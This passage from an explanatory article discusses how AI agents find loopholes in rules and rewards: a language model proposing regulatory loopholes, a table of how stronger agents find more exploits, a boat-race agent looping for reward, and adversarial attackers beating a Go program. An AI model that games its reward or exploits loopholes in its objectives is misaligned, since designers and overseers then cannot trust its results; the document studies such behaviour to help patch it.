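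Liu and colleagues propose the same use for their system. The 32 historical cases give a rough idea of what such a test would catch. In 10 rounds, the model found 61% of the loopholes that regulators later closed. In the drug patent case, its first patch matched a 2003 reform, the next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court ruling, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026.

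Some of this may have come from the model's training text, which probably included discussions of the same reforms. Sampling many plans from the model, with no patches and no reinforcement learning, takes less computation and found 54% of the historical loopholes. In the invented worlds, where memory would help less, sampling found 61% of the planted loopholes and reinforcement learning found 52%. A designer could therefore start by sampling many plans and leave reinforcement learning for later.

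A test that finds 61% of known loopholes misses 39%, and nobody knows how many others both the test and the regulators missed. About 9% of the model's strategies matched no historical amendment. Liu and colleagues say an expert must review these strategies, because some will be based on misunderstandings of the rules.

### What separates the two views

The two sides disagree more about which conditions are typical than about any single experiment. One condition is whether the designer can describe every way around a patch, which is possible for passing but not for rings.

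Another is how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose a game has 20 loopholes that score better than honest play. A weak agent has a 2% chance of finding each one during training, and a strong agent has a 20% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that an agent finds none of them is:

| Loopholes left | Weak agent finds none | Strong agent finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 1% |
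| 15 | 74% | 4% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% |

A designer watching the weak agent might see no exploits and conclude that the game is sound. Closing five loopholes hardly helps against the strong agent. The designer would have to close 18 of the 20 to get about the same protection that the weak agent's limits provided without any patches. A patch that has held for years against one generation of agents may therefore not hold against the next, unless it removes the option completely.

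A patch that removes the reason for an exploit can close more loopholes than one that forbids a specific act. The designer of the boat race needed three bans to stop three loops. If each target gives its reward only once, all three loops lose their value, along with any others the designer has not found. But changing the reward also affects normal play and can create a new problem. For example, a penalty for each step discourages pausing but can make a quick defeat attractive.

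A designer can test whether patches are working by training a new agent after each one and recording how much computing it needs to find the next exploit and how much it gains from that exploit. By this measure, nine rounds of defence in Go had mixed results. Against a defender using 256 visits per move, a new attacker was winning more than 60% of games after 500 GPU days, which was less training than the original ring attacker had needed to beat the undefended program. Against a defender using 4,096 visits, the new attacker's win rate stopped improving at 4%.
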